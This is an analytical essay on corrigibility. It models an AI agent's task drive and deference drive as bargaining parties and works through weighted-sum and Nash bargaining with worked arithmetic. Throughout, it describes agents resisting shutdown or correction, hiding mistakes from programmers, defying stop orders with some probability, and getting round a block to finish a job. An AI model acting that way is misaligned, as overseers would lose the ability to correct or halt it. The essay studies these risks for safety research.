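# The bargaining weight of a deference drive among an AI agent's learned drives

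## An agent modelled as a coalition of drives

An AI agent is a program that pursues some end through a series of actions, such as editing files, running code or sending messages, with little human help between them. Most current agents run on large neural networks. Training adjusts a network's numerical parameters until the agent's behaviour scores well, without anyone writing its aims into the network by hand, and the resulting tendencies can conflict. If training has rewarded an agent both for finishing its work and for stopping when a person says stop, the agent may have acquired a tendency towards each. The two are usually compatible, but they conflict when somebody tells the agent to stop a job that is nearly complete.

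One way to analyse such conflicts, taken from the economic theory of bargaining, treats each drive as a party with its own interests and the agent's behaviour as the settlement the parties reach. A drive is a learned tendency that favours some outcomes over others; other writers speak of subagents or shards. The two drives that matter here are the task drive, T, which favours completing the assigned work, and the deference drive, D, which favours accepting human correction, pausing or shutdown. D's bargaining weight determines whether people can still correct the agent when the correction interferes with its work.

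### Why deference is in question

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. They require at least four things of it. It lets its programmers alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself.

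They also explain why such systems might be rare. Suppose an agent maximises the expected value of a utility function U, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. The programmers notice a mistake in U and want to replace it with a better function, U*. The agent judges the replacement by U, and by that measure it is a loss, because the agent would stop working for U. So the agent has an incentive to prevent the change, or to hide whatever would prompt it, even if it knows that its programmers meant U* from the start. The same argument applies to shutdown, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) treats as the case in which the new goal is to shut down immediately. The agent doesn't need a survival instinct to resist, because almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that keeps running and keeps the goal.

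*“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argues that capability works against corrigibility. Solving hard problems means finding plans that nobody anticipated and getting around obstacles, and a programmer's safeguard is one more obstacle to the task. The supplement therefore calls corrigibility "anti-natural" and predicts that trying to make a system both very capable and very corrigible would probably break one property or the other. This prediction rests on conceptual arguments and on the trouble researchers have had defining corrigibility even for toy models, not on measurements of trained agents.

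D has to value correction itself, so that it gains when the agent complies, whatever the world looks like afterwards. It is not enough for the agent to prefer whatever its human overseer prefers. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* explains that such an agent cares about future states of the world, and the overseer's instructions matter to it only as evidence about which states to bring about. If it could get better evidence by other means, it might resist shutdown, take the overseer's brain apart to learn the preferences in full, and then produce the preferred future.

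Soares and colleagues examined an agent whose single utility function combines ordinary goals with a concern for deference. The agent follows an ordinary utility function unless its shutdown button is pressed, and then follows a shutdown function, which assigns a fixed utility to shutting down. If that utility is too low, the agent will spend effort on keeping the button unpressed. It gains from this when the added chance of staying on, multiplied by the utility advantage of staying on after the effort, exceeds the utility lost to the effort multiplied by the chance that the button would have stayed unpressed anyway. If the utility of shutting down is too high, the agent gains from getting the button pressed, and may do harm to alarm its programmers into pressing it. Yet in both cases the shutdown function alone ranks shutting down above carrying on. The strength of a concern for deference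 therefore depends on what the agent could gain elsewhere, and can't be determined from that concern alone.

They were also sceptical of any design in which one component restrains another. If a toaster is going to burn the bread, they remarked, the next step is not to add a cooling element that fights the heating coil. In their view, a safe agent should have no incentive to resist in the first place. An agent in which T pushes towards resistance while D holds it back is like the toaster with the cooling element. The objection is persuasive as advice to designers, but it doesn't settle what training produces, and developers may end up with an agent of this kind without having chosen it.

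### Drives that context switches on

The argument for resistance assumes that the agent pursues the same set of preferences in every situation. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory instead starts with how people come to value things. CHAI, an AI safety research centre at Berkeley where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, summarised the theory in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) as the view that human values are influences on decisions, formed by past reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. When a friend smiles at a joke, for example, the brain's reward centre responds, and the learning process strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell the joke. This forms a friendship shard, which influences the person's decisions in similar situations.

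Shard theorists expect reinforcement learning to do much the same to an artificial network, and they do not equate the training score with the trained system's aims. Pope told AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, that GPT-4's goal is not to minimise its prediction error, although training minimised that error. On this account, an agent rewarded in training for obeying stop orders need not care about obedience in general. It has a drive that responds to situations resembling the stop orders of its training, and that drive may not activate when a correction arrives in an unfamiliar form.

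Shard theory lacks a rule for combining shards. Its proponents say that active shards bid for plans in whatever ways were reinforced before, but by late 2022 they had not specified how a bid works, how much weight each shard carries or how the bids add up to an action. The LessWrong reference page *shard theory* comes closest to a bargaining model by suggesting that large networks may contain shards sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another. Many shards would be closer to reflexes. Shard theorists expect shards that plan ahead to gain influence at the expense of the rest. For example, a person's concern for her health can lead her to avoid the sweet shop, so that her craving is never triggered and gets no further reinforcement. A task drive with foresight could weaken D in the same way, by arranging the work so that people seldom have occasion to step in.

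In his essay *Coalitional agency* (2024), Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, assumes that an agent's goals act as subagents, each pursuing its own interests with some awareness of its situation. He also assumes that the agent has a higher-level goal of making its other goals more systematic, and that bargaining between this goal and the others shapes how they change. Outside incentives affect the goals' bargaining positions and how easily the goals can make binding agreements, but they don't dictate the result.

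Two of the consequences Ngo draws bear directly on D. A simple drive may keep its influence after its rivals have become far more intelligent, provided it locked that influence in early. A subagent on the side of humans might also gain influence because it could easily warn them about the other subagents, even if it never does so. Ngo calls all this speculative and identifies two weaknesses. The less a subagent resembles a whole worldview, the less plausible it is that it knows enough about its situation to bargain. Also, nothing outside the agent enforces a deal between its drives, so a later version of the agent may be under heavy pressure to break a commitment that has become burdensome.

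A coalition might not last. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes how pressure towards consistency could reach an agent. The agent may have an incentive to reform its own inconsistent preferences, and so may the designers or selection procedures that produce it, if they aim at success. If this pressure prevailed, the agent would again have something like the single function U. D's share would still matter, because the value this function placed on accepting correction, which might be zero, could depend on how strong a position D held while the drives were merging.

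### The terms of the model

A bargaining model makes these ideas more exact, but it assumes that each drive has a utility function and cares about nothing else, which shard theorists would grant only for some shards. It also assumes that trained networks contain such drives, and some versions let each drive have its own beliefs. These last two assumptions are open to dispute.

For an agent that maintains a company's software, T's utility function might give 1 to a repair that goes through without a halt and 0 to one that does not. An episode is one self-contained stretch of work, such as repairing a single fault. A routine episode involves no human correction, while a conflict episode is one where a correction would lower T's utility, as when an engineer orders the agent to drop a repair it has almost finished.

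A policy is a rule that says what the agent does after each possible history of observations and actions. For example, a policy might be to apply the repair once the tests pass, but to stop with probability one half if an engineer says stop. Because a policy can involve chance, its value to each drive is the average utility it brings that drive. A drive's stake in a decision is the difference the decision makes to that drive, measured on the drive's own utility scale. If pausing for a human check is worth 0.001 to D and carrying on is worth 0, D's stake in the pause is 0.001. A policy is Pareto optimal if no change could make it better for one drive without making it worse for another. A policy of deleting finished repairs without being asked is not Pareto optimal, because keeping them would help T without making D worse off.

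Calling a deference drive "strong" or "weak" tends to conflate three quantities. The first is how often the drive is active, which depends on the situations the agent meets. D may be inactive for weeks if nobody corrects anything. The second is how much the drive counts when active, which depends on how the agent combines its drives. A bargaining model tries to represent this with a number. The third is how often the drive prevails, which also depends on the opposing drives. An agent may do what D favours in nearly every episode simply because T did not conflict with D, and such a record is poor evidence of what will happen when the two do conflict. A drive that is rarely active may still prevail every time it is.

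### The standing example

An imaginary agent with two drives shows how these quantities differ. It works through 99 routine episodes and one conflict. Each episode can go T's way or D's way. In a routine episode, D's way is to pause and check with a human, and T's way is to carry on. In the conflict, D's way is to comply with the correction, and T's way is to finish the job regardless. The pay-offs are made up for illustration, and figures calculated from them are marked "own arithmetic".

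| Kind of episode | Number | T gains if it goes T's way | D gains if it goes D's way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99 | 1 each | 0.001 each |
| Conflict | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Most the drive can gain in all | 100 | 100 | 1.099 |

D's maximum is the 1 from the conflict plus 99 times 0.001 (own arithmetic). A utility scale has no natural unit, and multiplying all of D's figures by a thousand would describe the same drive, so the bottom row does not show that T is about ninety times as strong. Comparisons within one drive are meaningful. The conflict accounts for 91.0 per cent of D's possible gain and 1 per cent of T's (own arithmetic).

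The example may overstate T's loss from a pause, since T loses the whole value of the episode, while a real check might take a minute. But it also favours D by keeping the number of conflicts at one, so T cannot get rid of D by keeping people away.

Suppose the agent pauses in all 99 routine episodes and then defies the human in the conflict. D gets its preferred action in 99 of the 100 episodes, but its total is only 0.099, which is 9.0 per cent of its maximum. If the agent instead never pauses but complies in the conflict, D gets its preferred action once, and its total is 1, or 91.0 per cent of its maximum (own arithmetic). Someone who only counted episodes would call the first agent the deferential one. The first policy is not Pareto optimal, because T also does worse under it, with a total of 1 rather than 99 (own arithmetic).

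This is because a routine pause and compliance in the conflict each lower T's utility by 1, but compliance raises D's utility a thousand times as much as a pause does (own arithmetic). A Pareto-optimal policy therefore never gives up T's utility for routine pauses while there is still some chance that the agent defies the human in the conflict.

Suppose the agent handles every routine episode T's way and complies in the conflict with probability q. T's expected total is then 100 − q, and D's is q (own arithmetic). Raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 gives D 0.1 more and T 0.1 less. No value of q is better than another for both drives, so Pareto optimality doesn't determine q. It allows an agent that always complies, an agent that never does, and everything in between.

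## Two ways to combine drives: fixed weights and Nash bargaining

Pareto optimality does not determine how often the agent complies in a conflict, so a model of competing drives needs another rule to select one policy. The simplest rule multiplies each drive's utility by a fixed number and adds the results. Another, proposed by John Nash in 1950, multiplies the drives' gains together. The two rules can select the same policy, but the size of the stakes affects them differently, and only the first requires comparing the drives' utility scales.

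### Adding utilities with fixed weights

The main argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem on combining individuals' interests into one overall ranking. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, present a simple form of it with two assumptions. The first is that the individuals' rankings and the overall ranking all follow expected utility, which values a gamble at the average utility it brings. The second, a Pareto condition, is that a gamble at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. Together, these assumptions imply that the overall ranking must follow a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

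The core of the proof carries over to drives. Suppose an outcome can satisfy T, D, both or neither, and compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads satisfies both drives and tails satisfies neither. In the second, heads satisfies only T and tails satisfies only D. Each drive has an even chance of being satisfied in either toss, so by the Pareto condition the agent must be indifferent between them. If the agent's value for satisfying neither drive is set at 0, the first toss is worth half the value of satisfying both, and the second is worth half the sum of the values of satisfying T alone and D alone. Satisfying both must therefore be worth the sum of the two separate values, which are the aggregation weights. Diffractor's *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* gives a formula for this result, which for two drives is U = b + a_T·U_T + a_D·U_D. Neither weight can be negative, and the constant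 b doesn't affect any choice.

Harsanyi's theorem applies to an agent that ranks all gambles consistently, which a trained agent may not do. A geometric argument requires only that the policy be Pareto-optimal. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with T's total on the horizontal axis and D's total on the vertical axis. In the standing example the points fill a long, thin parallelogram, and the Pareto-optimal policies lie along two of its edges. One edge goes from T 100, D 0, where the agent never pauses and defies the human in the conflict, to T 99, D 1, where it complies. The other runs almost flat from there to T 0, D 1.099, where the agent also pauses in all 99 routine episodes (own arithmetic).

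This region is convex, because the agent can randomise between any two policies and so reach every point on the line between them. Through any point on the frontier, one can therefore draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights, and no policy has a higher weighted sum at those weights than the policy at that point. The weights stay the same throughout the run if the drives share the same beliefs, but they can shift towards the drive that predicts better if their beliefs differ, as in the model by Andrew Critch that *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes.

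The two edges have different slopes, so the agent's behaviour changes abruptly at two values of D's weight relative to T's (own arithmetic):

| D's weight divided by T's | What the agent does | T's total | D's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Never pauses, defies in the conflict | 100 | 0 |
| Between 1 and 1,000 | Never pauses, complies in the conflict | 99 | 1 |
| Above 1,000 | Pauses every time, complies in the conflict | 0 | 1.099 |

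An observer who saw the agent follow the middle policy could narrow D's relative weight only to a thousandfold range. If an agent complies with probability one half, its fixed weights must be equal, but at equal weights every probability of compliance gives the same total. Fixed weights therefore allow this behavior but don't explain why the agent settled on one half.

Under this rule, the rarity of conflicts doesn't change D's influence over them, even if there are a million routine episodes for each conflict. The weighted sum is a sum over episodes, so each episode can be settled separately. Each drive has a payoff of 1 at stake in a conflict, so the agent complies when D's weight is greater than T's and is indifferent when the two are equal.

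With fixed weights, the size of T's stake matters. Suppose D's weight is twice T's, and an engineer orders the agent to stop when it is about to finish a project worth 50 to T. Complying adds 2 to the weighted sum for D and subtracts 50 for T, so the agent carries on (own arithmetic). A large enough task stake can always outweigh a deference drive with a fixed weight, and corrections to large projects may be the ones people most need the agent to accept.

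### Why a weight needs a scale

"D has twice the weight of T" has no meaning until someone fixes the units of both utilities. If an analyst multiplies all of D's utilities by 10, they must divide D's weight by 10 to describe the same behaviour. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that one can even choose scales that absorb the weights, so that the agent adds the two utilities without weighting them. If the analyst multiplied D's utilities by a thousand but left its weight at twice T's, a routine pause would add 2 to the sum and subtract 1, so an agent that had never paused would pause every time (own arithmetic).

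One way to fix the units is to normalise each drive by its range, the distance between the worst and best totals it could receive. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, discuss this method for a person who must weigh the verdicts of different moral theories while unsure which is right. Weighing drives is a problem of the same form. In the standing example, T's range is 100 and D's is 1.099. Compliance and a routine pause each lower T's total by 0.01 of its range, but compliance raises D's total by 0.910 of its range and a pause raises it by only 0.0009. With equal weights on these normalised scales, the agent complies in the conflict and never pauses. D's normalised weight could fall to about 1.1 per cent of T's before the agent stopped complying (own arithmetic).

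Normalising by range therefore appears to favour D, but the outcome depends on which options count towards the range. Suppose the agent could also sabotage the company's software, with a total of −1,100 for T and 0 for D. The agent would never choose this, because both drives can do better. But it widens T's range to 1,200, so a pause now lowers T's total by only 0.0008 of its range, which is less than the 0.0009 D gains. Adding an option that neither drive favours has therefore turned an agent that never paused into one that always does (own arithmetic). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a similar case, in which a grant-maker receives a hopeless application to inject rats with random chemicals, and its presence alters the balance between the serious applications. They propose measuring the spread only among Pareto-optimal options, which would exclude the sabotage option.

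Normalisation is a convention the analyst chooses, and nothing in neural network training is known to equalise the ranges of a network's drives. From an agent's choices we can infer at most the product of a drive's weight and its scale, so claims about D's weight in a trained agent are claims about how the agent trades off particular outcomes.

### Strict priority for deference

A designer who worries that T might outweigh D could give D strict priority, so that T's utility counts only when policies give D equal utility. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, workshop paper, published February 2026) similarly proposes an agent with five separate utility functions, or "heads", ranked from highest to lowest priority: deference, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

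Nayebi's combination is a weighted sum with large enough gaps between the weights, though Nayebi calls it lexicographic, meaning that higher heads settle a choice before lower ones count. In the simplest version, the agent can act at once, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. The deference head gives 1 for waiting and −1 for either alternative, so waiting gains twice that head's weight. Before weighting, waiting can lose at most 2 on truthfulness, 1 on caution and 2B on the task, where B is the task utility's maximum size. Waiting is therefore always best if the deference weight exceeds the truthfulness weight, plus half the caution weight, plus B times the task weight. Two further conditions protect truthfulness and caution. If B is 1 and the caution penalty in the last condition is half a point, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy all three conditions (own arithmetic).

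The guarantee depends on the bound B. If the task utility could reach 100, the deference weight would have to exceed 100 to outweigh the task alone (own arithmetic). If the task utility had no upper limit, no finite weight would be enough.

Nayebi also considers agents that learn their heads imperfectly. The chance of a failure, such as acting without approval or lying, is at most a constant times the combined error in the learned utilities and the planning. With the weights above, the constant is 3.2, so a combined error of 0.01 allows failure in up to 3.2 per cent of cases (own arithmetic). Multiplying every weight by ten would shrink the constant but enlarge the errors in the weighted total by the same factor.

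In the standing example, D gains a little from each routine pause, so an agent that gave D strict priority would pause in all 99 routine episodes, and T's total would be 0 (own arithmetic). Waiting sacrifices much less in Nayebi's model, because the task goes ahead at full value once the human approves. Whether it is practical to give deference priority therefore depends on how small people can make the loss from each check. The design also assumes that developers write the ranking into the agent. Nayebi contrasts it with common methods of training on human feedback, which merge all norms into one learned score. The theorem doesn't guarantee anything about D's weight in agents trained that way.

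### Nash's rule

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two people should expect to get from a deal when several deals would benefit both. He assumed that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. If they fail to agree, each receives a fallback utility, and the pair of fallback utilities is called the disagreement point. How to choose this point for two drives is a separate problem, and for now each drive's fallback is 0.

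Nash looked for conditions that any reasonable settlement should meet. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets them out as four axioms:

- *Pareto optimality.* The parties settle on a Pareto-optimal outcome.
- *Symmetry.* If the situation looks the same from both sides, both parties receive the same.
- *Scale invariance.* Changing the units or the zero point of a party's utility does not change the settlement.
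- *Contraction independence.* If some options disappear, but the settlement the parties had chosen is still available, they keep it. Nash's followers often call this axiom the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Only one rule satisfies all four. For T and D, it selects the feasible policy that maximises

(u_T − d_T) × (u_D − d_D),

where u is the utility a drive receives under the policy and d is its utility at the disagreement point. Nash's proof begins by choosing units in which this policy gives each party a gain of exactly 1. In those units no feasible policy gives the two a combined gain of more than 2. If one did, mixing in a small chance of it would raise the product above 1, and the product was already at its maximum. All the feasible outcomes therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which the combined gain never exceeds 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality make (1, 1)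 the settlement for the larger set, and by contraction independence it is also the settlement for the original one.

Dropping symmetry allows the parties to differ in bargaining power. Kıbrıs notes that the remaining axioms lead to a weighted version of the rule, which for these two drives maximises

(u_T − d_T)^(1−p) × (u_D − d_D)^p.

Here p is D's bargaining power, between 0 and 1, and p = 0.5 gives the same policy as Nash's original formula. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use this version with a person's degree of confidence in each moral theory as the exponent. For a trained agent, p would have to summarise whatever training did to make one drive more influential than another.

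The product rule doesn't need the drives' utilities to be on a common scale. Multiplying D's utilities by 10 multiplies its gain by 10 under every policy, so the same policy still has the highest product. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, use this property to argue that a moral theory can't dominate a person's decisions just by assigning enormous values to its favoured outcomes. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter goods without money. Under the product rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5 on Nash's figures (own arithmetic). This doesn't show that Bill got the better deal, because each man's utilities are in their own arbitrary unit.

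### A single conflict

In the conflict episode alone, if the agent complies with probability q, D receives q on average and T receives 1 − q. The rule maximises q^p × (1 − q)^(1−p), which peaks at q = p. With p = 0.25, the product is 0.570 when the agent complies a quarter of the time, 0.520 when it complies a tenth of the time and 0.5 when it complies half the time (own arithmetic). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove more generally that, with two opposed options and each party's worst outcome as its fallback, the Nash solution matches a lottery in which each party dictates the choice with a probability equal to its bargaining power.

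Under Nash bargaining, the size of the stakes does not affect how likely the agent is to comply. If the unfinished project were worth 50 to T instead of 1, the agent would still comply with probability p, because changing T's units would turn the 50 back into a 1. With fixed weights, the larger stake could outweigh the deference drive. But a bargaining agent is not fully reliable even in a single conflict unless p is 1. With p = 0.9, it defies one correction in ten on average, and the chance of at least one defiance over ten conflicts settled separately is 65 per cent (own arithmetic).

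When an agent can obey a correction in part, we can't tell from the extent of its compliance whether its deference drive is weak or easily satisfied. Kıbrıs works through a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff. When both sides' payoffs rise in proportion to what they obtain, they split the difference. When the candidate's payoff is instead the square root of the tariff, so that it cares most about the first few concessions, the tariff it obtains falls from one half to one third. The same would happen to a deference drive that gained most of its utility from the first steps of compliance. If an engineer ordered the agent to undo thirty changes, D had such a square-root utility and the drives had equal bargaining power, the agent would undo ten. It would also undo ten if D had proportional utility and a bargaining power of one third (own arithmetic).

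### The weights implied by a bargain

Nash's change of units also connects his rule to fixed weights. In the new units the settlement has the highest combined gain of any feasible policy, which makes it the best policy under a weighted sum with equal weights. Converting back to the original units divides each drive's weight by the gain it received. Bargaining power enters as a multiplier, so the implied weight of drive i is

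p_i / (u_i − d_i).

Calculus gives the same answer. Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising its logarithm, (1 − p)·log(u_T − d_T) + p·log(u_D − d_D). A small increase in a drive's utility raises this logarithm by the size of the increase times p_i/(u_i − d_i). No feasible change from the Nash settlement can raise the logarithm, so the settlement also maximises a weighted sum of the drives' utilities, with each weight fixed at the value of p_i/(u_i − d_i) at the settlement. The bargain determines these weights, so nobody has to choose them beforehand.

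Nash bargaining gives more weight per unit to a drive that has gained little than to one that has gained a lot. In the standing example as a whole, with equal bargaining power and fallbacks of 0, an agent that never pauses and complies with probability 0.1 gives T 99.9 and D 0.1. Each unit of D's utility then counts 999 times as much as a unit of T's, so more compliance raises the product and the agent moves towards full compliance. At full compliance, T has 99 and D has 1, and D's weight has dropped to 99 times T's. The only way to give D more is to pause in routine episodes, where D gains 0.001 for each 1 that T loses. At a weight of 99, that gain counts for only 0.099, less than T's loss of 1, so the agent doesn't pause in those episodes (own arithmetic). A fixed-weight agent follows the same policy when D's relative weight is anywhere between 1 and 1,000.

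Implied weights are a poor guide to bargaining power, though. In the single conflict, each drive's gain equals its power (p for D, 1 − p for T), so both implied weights are 1 (own arithmetic). An analyst who inferred the weights from the agent's behaviour would find them equal whether the agent complied nine times in ten or once in ten.

### The independence objection

The Nash rule satisfies Harsanyi's Pareto condition, so it must break his other assumption, that the agent's own ranking of gambles follows expected utility. It breaks the independence axiom, which requires that if one gamble is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. An agent that obeys this axiom never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results. But in the single conflict with equal bargaining power, the Nash rule ranks a coin toss between compliance and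 defiance above the certainty of either, because the product is 0.25 for the toss and 0 for each certain option (own arithmetic).

An agent that would comply half the time in a conflict may never comply if its drives settle their policy in advance. Suppose the conflict has an even chance of occurring, and if it doesn't, the agent can file an incident report, which is worth 1 to D and nothing to T. Without an agreement between the drives, it files nothing. The best bargain is to file the report if there is no conflict and defy the human if there is. Each drive then expects 0.5, for a product of 0.25. Tossing a coin in the conflict would give T 0.25 and D 0.75, for a product of 0.19 (own arithmetic). So when the conflict does occur, the agent defies the human because D would have gained from the report if there had been no conflict.

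How serious this is depends on whether a coalition has to be rational in the same sense as an individual. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo draws on Scott Garrabrant's work on "geometric rationality", which ranks gambles by a product of the parties' expected utilities, as Nash's rule does. Garrabrant rejects independence for such groups, arguing that a group that cares about fairness has good reason to consider how each member fares across all possible outcomes, including those that never happen, which independence forbids. Ngo finds the arguments persuasive but leaves open which axiom should replace independence. Independence is also disputed for individuals. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* reports the standard objection that it conflicts with some seemingly rational preferences, such as paying extra for certainty or avoiding gambles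 with unknown odds.

The reply works only if the drives keep their agreement. Suppose the agent settles a conflict by a coin toss and the coin comes up for compliance. If the drives can then bargain again, the Nash rule selects another toss, and does so after every result. A couple or a company can hold its members to the first result, but Ngo concedes that nothing outside an agent enforces a deal between its drives. The defence of the Nash rule is therefore weaker for drives than for groups of people.

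Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object to the Nash rule because of the options it treats as equivalent, not because breaking independence is an objection in itself, since any rule that truly differs from adding up expected values must break some axiom of expected utility. Many people who are torn between two charities would rather split their donation than toss a coin and give everything to the winner. If each charity's benefit is proportional to the money it gets, the Nash rule ranks an even split no higher than the coin toss. The same equivalence would worry an engineer who asked an agent to undo thirty changes, since undoing fifteen is very different from an even chance that the agent ignores the order. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a weighted sum with normalised scales. However, they were asking how a person ought to decide, and an unattractive rule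 might still describe what a trained network does.

### A different fourth axiom

Contraction independence is the most disputed of Nash's axioms. Critics argue that the best a party could hope for affects what it will accept, even if it never gets that much. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced contraction independence with monotonicity and proved that the resulting four axioms also single out one solution. Monotonicity requires, roughly, that new options favouring a party do not leave it worse off. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of its aspiration, which is the most it could gain from any agreement the other party would accept.

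In the single conflict both drives have an aspiration of 1, so each gets one half, as under Nash's original rule. Over the whole run, the two rules give different results. T's aspiration is 100 and D's is 1.099, so if T gets 99 and D gets 1, they reach 99 per cent and 91 per cent of their aspirations. To equalise these fractions, the agent complies in the conflict and also pauses in about 7 of the 99 routine episodes, which leaves each drive with 91.7 per cent of its aspiration (own arithmetic).

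If the agent can no longer pause, the Nash settlement stays at T 99, D 1, since it involved no pauses. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, D's aspiration falls to 1, and the agent complies with probability 0.990 instead of always (own arithmetic). A developer who removed routine check-ins to save time would therefore make the agent slightly less reliable in the conflict under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, but not under the Nash rule. We can't tell from either set of axioms which rule a trained network would follow.

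## What happens if the drives do not agree

The calculations so far set the disagreement point at 0 for both drives, but other values are just as easy to defend. If D's bargaining power is 0.05, the agent in the standing example may always, sometimes or never comply, depending only on what would happen if its drives failed to agree.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out two effects of the fallback. A party never accepts a settlement that leaves it worse off than its fallback, which rules out some policies. A party that gains little from an agreement is also in a strong position, because it loses little if the talks fail. In the single conflict with equal bargaining power, the agent complies half the time when both fallbacks are 0. Suppose a breakdown would still be worth 0.6 to T, perhaps because a confused agent usually finishes the job anyway. Any probability of compliance above 0.4 would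 then leave T worse off than its fallback, and the Nash settlement drops to 0.2, although p is still 0.5 (own arithmetic).

*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) describes two moral theories that divide a person's charity budget. One favours saving lives, while the other holds that the Earth is overpopulated and favours having fewer people. If their budgets are equal, spending on their first choices would cancel out, so both do better by funding poverty relief, which each ranks almost as high. But if the life-saving theory has £1,000 and its rival has £1, the richer theory may do better by funding its own first choice. Its rival can undo only a tiny part of the work, and so has almost nothing to offer in a bargain.

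### How often the agent complies

Both effects show up in a formula for the standing example. Suppose D gives way in the routine episodes, so that the agent never pauses, and the drives bargain only over q, the probability that the agent complies in the conflict. Let S be the most T can get, which is 100, and s what T loses by complying, which is 1. T's total is then S − sq and D's is q. With fallbacks d_T and d_D, the Nash rule maximises

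(S − sq − d_T)^(1−p) × (q − d_D)^p.

At the maximum, a small rise in q must add as much to the logarithm of this product through D's gain as it takes away through T's loss:

(1 − p)s / (S − sq − d_T) = p / (q − d_D).

Solving for q, and remembering that a probability can't exceed 1, gives

q = min(1, p(S − d_T)/s + (1 − p)d_D).

(S − d_T)/s is the number of such conflicts T could concede before it reached its fallback, and d_D is the least compliance D would accept. The formula averages the two, weighted by the drives' bargaining powers. When both fallbacks are 0, T could concede 100 conflicts, but the run contains only one. D therefore needs very little power to win it, and q reaches 1 as soon as p reaches 0.01 (own arithmetic).

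The formula applies to bargains in which D concedes the routine episodes. A sufficiently powerful D would get full compliance and also some pauses. With both fallbacks at 0, this happens when p exceeds about 0.91 (own calculation).

### Which event counts as disagreement

The kind of failure that the fallback, or disagreement point, should represent depends on why the parties want to settle. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied two models in which the parties take turns making offers. In one, the parties want to settle because they dislike delay, and in the other because the negotiations might break down. As these pressures become very small, each model's outcome approaches the Nash solution, provided the analyst uses the disagreement point that fits that model.

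*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a later survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), explains how to choose the fallback. If the main pressure to agree is the risk of breakdown, the fallback is what each party receives after a breakdown, and the parties' bargaining powers approach equality. If the main pressure is impatience, the fallback is what each party receives if they argue forever. More patient parties then have more bargaining power, because each party's power is inversely proportional to its discount rate, the rate at which delay reduces the value of a deal.

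D's bargaining power, p, and the fallback cannot always be chosen separately. Suppose delay reduces T's utility by 3 per cent a minute, because the work has a deadline, and D's by 1 per cent. If impatience is the only pressure to agree, p is 0.75, but if the risk of breakdown dominates, p is close to 0.5 (own arithmetic). An analyst who changed the assumption about disagreement but kept the same p would be mixing two models.

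The survey also distinguishes what people receive during a stalemate from what they could get by leaving. In a wage dispute, the fallback is what the workers and the employer receive while the strike lasts. A job that a worker could take elsewhere is an outside option, and it affects the settlement only if it is worth more than the worker would have received anyway. If two equally patient people are dividing a dollar, with almost no delay between offers, and they get nothing during a stalemate, they split it evenly. If one of them could leave with 30 cents, the split stays even because staying is worth 50. If that person could leave with 60 cents, they would get 60 cents of the dollar. Someone who wrongly treated the 30 cents as the fallback would predict a share of 65 cents (own arithmetic). Binmore and colleagues remark that economists commonly use the outside option as the fallback when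 they model wage negotiations.

The same mistake is possible with drives. Suppose T could force the unfinished job through by getting round a block, losing half a unit in the process. T would end with 99.5 and D with 0. With equal bargaining power, treating this outcome as the fallback gives a compliance probability of 0.25. Treating it as an exit from a stalemate worth 0 to both gives 0.5, because compliance falls only until the exit is no better for T than the bargain (own arithmetic).

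These results depend on the bargaining procedure. In the survey's main model, a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, as in face-to-face haggling. If a party can instead leave after the other side's refusal, as in a deal struck quickly over the telephone, the model has several equilibria, and the threat to leave is credible in only some of them. It is hard to say which procedure a neural network resembles, if either.

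### Fallbacks chosen as threats

A party may also be able to choose what happens if the talks fail. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory to cover this case. Each party first commits itself to a threat, an action it will take if there is no agreement. The two threats fix the disagreement point, and the Nash rule then determines the settlement. Binmore and colleagues report that the game always has an equilibrium, a pair of threats that neither party would change alone, and that every equilibrium leads to the same settlement. An effective threat greatly lowers the other party's fallback but lowers one's own only a little.

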